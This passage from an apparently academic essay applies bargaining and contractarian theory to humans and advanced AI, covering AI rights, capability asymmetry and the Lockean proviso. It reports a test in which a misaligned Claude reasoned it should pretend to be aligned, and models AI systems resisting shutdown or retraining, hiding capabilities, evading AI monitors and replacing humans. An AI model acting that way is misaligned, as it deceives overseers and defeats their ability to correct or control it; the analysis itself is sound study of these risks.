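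A system that could tell a test from a real deal might keep its agreements only in tests. Salib and Goldstein report that Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, one with unwanted goals. During a safety test, it reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed. The experiment shows why a good test record can mislead, though it doesn't show that ordinary systems behave this way. The researchers could also read the model's written reasoning, and they would know less about a system that could plan the same thing without writing it down.

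Program equilibrium has two further advantages over a deal between a person and an AI system. Adam's program stays the same after Eve's has read it, whereas a company can retrain its AI system after the deal. The two programs can also read each other, whereas a person has no code for the AI system to read.

### When the AI reads people better than they read it

Gauthier's argument works only if people can read each other well enough that *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*, but he assumes everyone is equally good at this. Suppose instead that an AI system can always tell whether a person will keep a bargain, but people sometimes misjudge AI systems. Now let *p* be the chance that a trustworthy person trusts a trustworthy system, and *q* the chance that she trusts one that will cheat her.

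With the original payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a trustworthy system averages 1 + *p* in its meetings with trustworthy people, and a cheating system averages 1 + 2*q*. Both get 1 from everyone else. Trustworthiness therefore pays the system only if

*p* > 2*q*.

Because the AI system never mistakes a cheat for a trustworthy person, it does better by being trustworthy if people trust trustworthy systems more than twice as often as they trust cheats. This holds however rare trustworthy people are, but it requires people to read AI systems well. If they trust 80 percent of the trustworthy systems and 50 percent of the cheats, a trustworthy system's average payoff with trustworthy people is 1.8 and a cheat's is 2.

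The person, by contrast, can't get away with cheating because the system would see it coming, so being untrustworthy gets her 1 every time. The side whose intentions are easier to detect therefore has more reason to be honest. If people realise that the AI gains by cheating, they should stop trusting any AI system, and both sides will get 1 from meetings that could have given them 2. A system that could gain from honest deals would then have a reason to help people inspect it, while one that already benefits from misplaced trust would have a reason to make the inspection fail.

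Gauthier imagined people choosing their own dispositions, but developers largely shape an AI system's dispositions through training. A developer who keeps whichever versions seem trustworthy will still keep any untrustworthy ones that are good at appearing otherwise.

### Rights to contract and own property

As in the folk theorem, continued dealings could give both sides a reason to keep agreements even if neither can tell what the other intends. Salib and Goldstein use this idea to argue for giving advanced AI systems some legal rights.

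They start from present law, under which a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them. The company has a reason to replace a system whose goals only partly match its own, and the system has a reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI as two players and give them these payoffs, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
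| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For humans, "attack" includes shutting the system down or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein model the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack. They accept that a Stag Hunt or a game of chicken might describe the situation instead, but they choose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

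Salib and Goldstein next consider a right not to be shut down that still lets humans make the system work for them. Suppose this right guarantees the AI a payoff of *t* and leaves humans with 5,000 − *t*. The AI prefers obeying to fighting if *t* is more than 1,000, and humans prefer using the AI to leaving it alone if *t* is less than 2,000. They choose 1,500, which meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the guarantee, so the AI would have little reason to rely on it.

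Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The two sides couldn't use a contract to rule out war, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce the contract. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to trade again. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than either could get from a one-sided attack. As with the folk theorem, the argument requires that neither side knows which deal will be the last.

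Salib and Goldstein point out that the resulting game is a Stag Hunt, in which peaceful trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. How much trust does peace then require? Let *V* be the total value of trade to each side, and *c* the chance, as the AI sees it, that humans will trade instead of attacking. Trading is worth *cV* to the AI, and attacking is worth 5,000*c* + 1,000(1 − *c*). Trading is better when

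*c* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 5,001, the AI must be more than 99.9 percent sure of humans' intentions. It must be more than 50 percent sure if *V* is 6,000, and more than about 17 percent sure if *V* is 10,000. So 1,667 deals would be enough only for parties who were almost certain of each other, and less certain parties would need to expect much more trade.

Salib and Goldstein think early rights could supply some of this confidence. Humans would give something up by granting rights to systems still weak enough to dominate, so doing so would be better evidence of human intentions than a promise. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that people would probably override these rights if AI systems did something frightening. Granting rights that are easier to cancel gives AI systems weaker evidence of human intentions.

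### How much the future has to count

Salib and Goldstein's calculation gives the last deal as much weight as the first. They say that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If *δ* is again the weight of the next round, trade that never ends is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than the 5,000 from a successful attack only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of deals would make trade more attractive than a successful attack.

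Even if the AI were perfectly patient, a one-in-a-thousand chance at each deal that humans would cancel its rights would have the same effect. Larger deals would make peace easier to sustain. If each were worth 30, *δ* would only need to exceed 0.994. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, but their argument depends on how large the gains from trade are relative to what an attacker could seize. They keep the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000 while trade makes both sides richer, although a richer world would contain more to seize.

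Their evidence from human societies gives the general idea some support. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases humans were trading with humans, and neither side could expect to do without the other's labour altogether.

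Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems could still gain from human labour after surpassing people at every task. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, a system short of computer chips might pay people to do work that would otherwise use chip time. If it was short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein also accept that a sufficiently powerful system could win a war with trivial losses and have no use for trade, in which case contract and property rights would give it no reason to leave people alone.

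### Failures of information and commitment

War wastes resources, so two rational sides should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. The Center on Long-Term Risk sets out three reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave why they might fight anyway. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

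Salib and Goldstein apply the problems of information and commitment to humans and AI. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40 percent from war, and both would prefer any division that gave each more than that.

Now suppose that each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects 56 percent from war, and no division can give both that much. The same problem arises whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. Either side could try to correct the other's estimate, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems partly because such rights would make it harder for people to judge what the systems can do.

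Perfect information wouldn't solve the commitment problem. Suppose everyone knows that the AI would have a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 64 percent of all resources. If they wait, the AI will expect 64 percent from fighting and won't settle for less, so humans will get at most 36 percent. The AI might promise now to accept a smaller share next year, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Humans would therefore do better to attack now. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who said that Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens made war inevitable.

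They argue that contract rights avoid the trap because trade creates new wealth, but it has to create a lot. Suppose trade would raise the total from 100 to 150 if the two sides stayed at peace. Next year, the AI could expect 64 from a war and humans 16. If they avoided war, and each side got what it could expect from war plus half of the remaining 70, humans would end up with 51, which is still less than the 64 they could expect from attacking now. On these assumptions, trade would have to add more than 76 before humans preferred to wait.

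Property rights could also make the AI stronger sooner, because it could buy computing power or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and require them to disclose information to regulators. They argue that rights make such rules enforceable, since a system with property has something to lose. Regulators would still have to detect violations by systems they don't fully understand.

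Some disputes are over things the parties can't divide, such as whether a company will delete a particular system. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a way to settle such disputes, based on the work of the political scientist Robert Powell. If both sides trusted a simulation of the conflict, they could accept its result instead of fighting. The loser would still have to honor that result, so this solution also depends on commitment.

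### Acting on what other people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use bargaining theory for a different purpose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They propose that an AI system should act on what the people affected by its decisions would agree to. The system works out a bargain between other parties, as an arbitrator might, and needn't have goals of its own or gain anything from the result. Their "contractualism" is again closer to contractarianism, since self-interested agents join a contract because each expects to do better than with their best outside option.

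Suppose an AI system manages bookings for a village hall, and a choir and a chess club want the same evening. It could ask them to negotiate, simulate a negotiation from what it knows about their needs, or apply a rule such as "first come, first served". The simulation and the rule are shortcuts, like the ones Levine finds in human moral judgment. In one version of the proposal, the system scores an arrangement by the product of everyone's gains over a non-cooperative baseline, as in the Nash bargaining solution, and chooses the method with the highest expected score after a deduction for the time and effort the method takes.

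That subtraction makes the system's choice of how much effort to use depend on the units in which gains are measured, although the Nash solution doesn't depend on them. Suppose the rule would give the choir and the club gains of 4 each with no effort penalty, while a simulated negotiation would give them 5 and 4 with a penalty of 5. The rule scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the simulation scores 5 × 4 − 5 = 15, so the system should use the rule. If the club's gains are measured in units half the size, the scores become 4 × 8 = 32 and 5 × 8 − 5 = 35, so the system should run the simulation.

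The proposal could protect people whom self-interested bargainers would leave out. The product includes everyone the decision affects, whether or not they can help or retaliate, and it falls to zero if any of them gains nothing. A system that counted Dan, the worker who could never contribute to the sickness fund, would look for an arrangement that benefited him too. But he would be protected only because the designers chose to count him, since the other workers had no selfish reason to. Levine and colleagues also exclude agreements that depend on deception, manipulation or coercion, a condition that a party with a useful threat would have no selfish reason to accept.

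People would still need grounds for trusting the system, even though it isn't a party to the agreement. It might misjudge what the chess club wants, or its developer might have trained it to favour paying customers. The club could correct a misjudgment if the system asked its members instead of simulating them, and Levine and colleagues think actual bargaining is especially important in new situations that involve many parties. But asking the members wouldn't reveal a hidden bias towards customers. Somebody would have to test the system or learn to interpret its internal workings to find that.

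## What bargaining would leave to humans facing much stronger AI

Even if people and AI systems kept every agreement, the terms could leave people badly off. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and a much stronger party may be able to make failure very bad for the other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out when a peaceful bargain would leave people better or worse off than they were before AI.

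### Dividing one unit of resources

In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share *x* and the AI getting 1 − *x*. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans can get the same payoff with a share of 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Let *h* be the share they need to match their pre-AI payoff.

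The AI has a goal of its own. Its capability, *κ*, is how much of that goal it achieves with one unit of resources when it is fully productive. It is fully productive only if humans get at least a share *m*, which keeps their labour and institutions going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction *θ* of the full level. This fraction measures the AI's independence. At *θ* = 0 it can do nothing without humans, and at *θ* = 1 it doesn't need them.

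Finally, *α* measures alignment, the weight the AI gives to the human payoff. The AI tries to maximize

(1 − *α*) × its goal output + *α* × the human payoff.

If *α* is 0, the AI gives humans resources only to get something in return.

### When exchange is enough

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans. If it leaves them a share *x* that is large enough to keep their institutions going, it achieves *κ*(1 − *x*). If it does without them and keeps everything, it achieves *κθ*. It therefore gains by sharing only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Humans do better than before AI only if *x* is more than *h*. Some share can satisfy both sides only if

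*θ* < 1 − max(*h*, *m*).

With *h* at 0.2 and *m* no larger, exchange can benefit both sides only if the AI's independence is below 0.8. If its independence is 0.5, any human share between 0.2 and 0.5 would benefit both. If it is 0.9, the AI will give up at most 0.1, and humans get a payoff of 0.39 instead of 0.63.

Capability doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies what the AI achieves with humans and what it achieves without them by the same factor. A highly capable AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to pay them, while a less capable one with its own robots and mines may not. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on human work, as well as what they can do.

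Competition between AI systems doesn't remove the limit. Rival systems would bid for human help up to its full value, 1 − *θ*, but that value falls to zero as *θ* approaches 1. The example of the lawyer who pays an accountant shows that human work may still be worth something to an AI that does everything better, but the work has to be worth more than the resources people need to live as well as before.

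### Bargaining power and threats

Meeting the condition makes a good deal for humans possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose the AI can do nothing without humans, *m* is 0.05, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave humans with a payoff of 0.32, half of what they had before AI. A share of 0.08 would give them 0.33, so an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it was more patient or could commit itself first, could get them to accept that share. Humans would then have about half their pre-AI payoff, even though the AI depended on them completely.

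Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Without alignment, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the gap. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

Humans may be able to make threats too. Suppose the AI would lose a fraction *g* of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity if bargaining broke down. The most it will give up then rises from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *g*. If the AI is fully independent, humans can keep their pre-AI payoff only if *g* is more than *h*, so in the example they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. If they could destroy 30 percent today, and the AI's potential output grew tenfold while the damage they could do stayed the same,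 that fraction would fall to 3 percent. An AI that gives humans a share only to avoid damage would be better off with no humans around, so the arrangement isn't mutually advantageous relative to the AI's no-interaction baseline.

The AI's dependence on humans doesn't protect every group of them. If several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would get if bargaining failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing the AI depends on. Without any alignment, this group stays above its pre-AI payoff until *θ* reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs *α* to be 0.81 to do the same when *θ* is only 0.5. The difference comes from his assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

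### How much the AI would have to care

When the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, they can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Leaving them the share *h* costs the AI *κh* of its goal output and gives them a payoff of 0.63. It prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63*α* is more than (1 − *α*)*κh*, so

*α* > *κh*/(*κh* + 0.63).

With *h* at 0.2, the alignment weight must be at least about 0.76 when capability is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. No bargaining rule allows lower weights. An AI with all the bargaining power chooses the share it likes best, so humans get all the resources they need only if the AI prefers giving them even the last bit to keeping it. The required weights then rise to about 0.84 and 0.98.

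A weight such as 0.76 means little by itself because it depends on the units used for payoffs. If the same human payoffs were written as numbers ten times as large, the same AI behaviour would require a weight of only 0.24. Mohseni's main claim is that, in any fixed units, the required weight approaches 1 as capability rises.

That claim assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as it becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with what humans would get from them. This is partly plausible, since more resources would help with almost any open-ended goal. But an AI's goals might require only a limited number of things, or human productivity might keep pace with its capability. If *s* rose from 5 to 50 while capability rose from 10 to 100, humans would need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum weight would stay at 0.76. Mohseni found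 that 42 percent of his combinations required a weight of 0.9 or more when he assumed that the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and that none did when he assumed it didn't.

The choice of bargaining rule matters much less here than it did for Ada and Ben. In a separate comparison, with independence above 0.8, the median required weight was about 0.96 or 0.97 under the Nash solution, the equal-gains rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which matches Gauthier's 1986 rule for two parties.

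Alignment also has to last while developers copy and modify AI systems. Suppose that systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and that aligned systems leave humans 20 percent of their resources while misaligned ones leave nothing. Misaligned systems will spread unless sanctions take at least 20 percent of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 30 percent of what they hold, the average loss is only 15 percent. Using AI systems as monitors adds a tipping point. Suppose monitors would catch 80 percent of misaligned systems if all the monitors were aligned, and would take half their resources. If the catch rate falls in proportion as misaligned systems replace aligned monitors, then once more than half of all systems are misaligned, the aligned ones die out.

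People could try to stop AI development before they lost their leverage. This is an instance of the commitment problem between a rising power and a declining one, and moderate alignment can make it worse. In a numerical example with many possible later situations, humans stopped development in 65 percent of them when the AI had no alignment, which left both sides worse off. With an alignment weight of 0.8, they stopped it in 86 percent, because the fairly well aligned AI had given them such good terms early on that they had more to lose. They never stopped it when the weight was above 0.998.

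Humans would also need to know when to halt an AI system. If people would halt any system they found to be highly capable, even an aligned system that wanted to keep running could have a reason to hide its abilities. Catching a system doing this would therefore not show that it was misaligned.

### Objections to the model

Very unequal partnerships sometimes last a long time. Cells have kept their mitochondria, the structures that supply most of their energy, for over a billion years. Mohseni argues that in such cases the stronger partner usually still needs the weaker one. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles. Other weak partners survive because the stronger one controls their reproduction,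 as farmers do with livestock, but people who hope for a partnership with AI don't want to be controlled in that way.

An independent AI might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that people would be as well off as before if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything they have. But the AI could make people poorer without attacking them, for example by outbidding them for land and energy.

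Laws that penalize mistreating humans count as human leverage in the model, but only while the penalty is large compared with what the AI can produce. Beyond that point, enforcing the law against an AI stronger than any human court would take either another AI, whose own alignment would then matter, or a constraint built into the system, which is a kind of alignment. Binmore similarly argued that police and judges are themselves players in the game of life.

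The least certain assumption in Mohseni's model may be that independence will keep rising with capability. New tasks that only people can do might continue to appear, and governments or companies might choose to keep people in essential jobs. If *θ* stays low, his condition implies that exchange could still benefit both sides.

### An AI that lives off human output

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's account of autocrats. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but a ruler who expects to stay takes less, because he wants the villagers to keep producing.

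Suppose an AI can take everything people have, which is worth 10 to it. People would then have little reason to work, so it could take only 1 a year afterwards. Alternatively, it can tax them 4 a year. If *δ* is again the weight it gives to next year, taxing is worth 4/(1 − *δ*) and taking everything is worth 10 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so taxing is better if *δ* is above 2/3. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan.

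He describes two other restraints. If people can move to territory controlled by a rival AI, the local AI has a reason to take less from them. If an AI has only one chance to take what people have, they can produce only what they need to survive until it pays them in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet.

This is a good reply to the claim that a selfish superintelligence would be bound to destroy people. But the AI in this model taxes people and gives them nothing in return, so they are worse off than they would be without it. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery. A patient owner would provide food, education and health care if this increased what it could extract over the long run.

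The argument also requires that the AI gain more from human output than from any other use of the same resources. Suppose it could take the 10 and spend it on machines that would occupy the humans' land and produce 5 a year, starting next year. That plan is worth 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is more than taxing yields once *δ* is above 0.8. So patience, which would stop the AI from plundering people, could also lead it to replace them. If the machines produced less than 4 a year, patience would protect people, and the AI would still depend on them in Mohseni's terms.

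Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient but harms people as a side effect, as a polluting factory does. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. But if it wants nothing that people own or make, it is hard to see what they would pay it with.

### The baseline for humans and AI

Neither author draws conclusions about what morality is, and Mohseni says he isn't claiming that the pre-AI baseline is the right standard for judging the outcome. But the model is a problem for the identity claim, whichever baseline the claim's defender chooses.

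Suppose he measures advantage from the disagreement point, as Viminitz recommends. Humans who accept a share of 0.08 get 0.33 instead of 0.32, and the AI gets 92 percent of its potential output instead of nothing. Both sides gain, no resources go to waste, and neither side would do better by withdrawing. The arrangement satisfies the identity claim, so it would be moral, even though the AI had taken half of what people once enjoyed by using its power to hurt them. Ada did the same to Ben when she threatened his crates. On Binmore's account of how custom adjusts to power, people might come to think the arrangement fair.

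If the identity theorist measures from the no-interaction baseline instead, he can reject this arrangement, because humans would be better off without the AI. But once *θ* reaches 0.8, no arrangement with an AI that doesn't care about people leaves both sides above that baseline. Since he holds that morality consists of mutually advantageous arrangements, an AI that took everything would then break no moral rule. He therefore has to accept either a morality that lets the AI impoverish people or one that gives them no protection when they most need it.

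Gauthier imposes the Lockean proviso before bargaining starts. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, explains that the proviso ensures each person has, at every stage, at least what she could expect from the stage before. If so, humans are entitled to their pre-AI payoff, and an AI that used its power to push them below it would violate the proviso.

Gauthier's exception for a party that would otherwise worsen its own position complicates this verdict. Without humans, a fully independent AI would have all the resources, so leaving people any share makes it worse off. Read literally, the exception lets it take everything. Gauthier could reply that if humans had never existed, nobody would have built the AI, so all its wealth comes from dealing with them. Mohseni sets the AI's origin aside and counts only what it could produce without human help. As with parents and their children, the verdict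 depends on whether we imagine that humans never existed or only that they are absent once the AI exists.

Even if the proviso condemns the AI's conduct, the AI needs a reason to comply. Gauthier's answer to the masters was that former slaves would refuse to cooperate on unfair terms. When *θ* is 0.5, the AI would lose half its output if all humans refused, so it would have a good reason to offer them more. However, human groups that could replace one another would have to refuse together, as the Blues would in a strike. When *θ* is 1, the AI would lose nothing if all humans refused. Gauthier writes, in a passage that Lehning quotes, "Morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals," but such an AI would not need anyone's agreement.

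An AI with a high enough alignment weight would leave people the means to live as well as before. But it would do so because it cared how their lives went, and contractarians hoped to explain morality without relying on that motive.

### AI systems weaker than humans

People can still delete or retrain most AI systems whenever they like. If morality is nothing more than a mutually advantageous equilibrium, people owe these systems no more than they would owe the creatures Hume imagined, who are too weak to resist us, unless the systems have something to offer or withhold.

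That conclusion would be harmless if the systems had no experiences, but the identity claim makes it irrelevant whether they do. Suppose a company learned that one of its systems suffered when it performed a certain task. If the company could train the system never to refuse, the suffering would give it no claim against the company. A system that controlled a city's electricity would have a claim even if it felt nothing, because people would need to bargain with it.

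The proviso doesn't help the weaker system much. It gives people a right to the abilities they could use if others were absent, but a system that runs on a company's computers couldn't use its abilities without people to supply the electricity. So it would gain a right to its abilities only when it could run without human help, and by then it would need less protection.

Salib and Goldstein argue that even people mainly worried about AI suffering should favour contract and property rights over a right not to be shut down. Humans would have less reason to withdraw rights that let both sides trade, and a system with money can pursue whatever is good for it even if nobody else knows what that is. Their argument is reasonable for systems that can refuse work and have something to sell. It is weaker where a customer can choose among many identical copies, because Mohseni's result about human suppliers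 would then apply to the copies, which would undercut one another unless they bargained as a group.

People who object to living on a share of 0.08 need a reason that doesn't depend on how strong they are. They might say that their lives can go well or badly and that the AI is making them go badly. If that is a good reason, it also protects any weaker AI system whose existence can go well or badly. They could say instead that they were here first, or that they built the AI. This would protect humans without protecting weaker AI systems, but they would still have to explain why being first should matter more than being strong.
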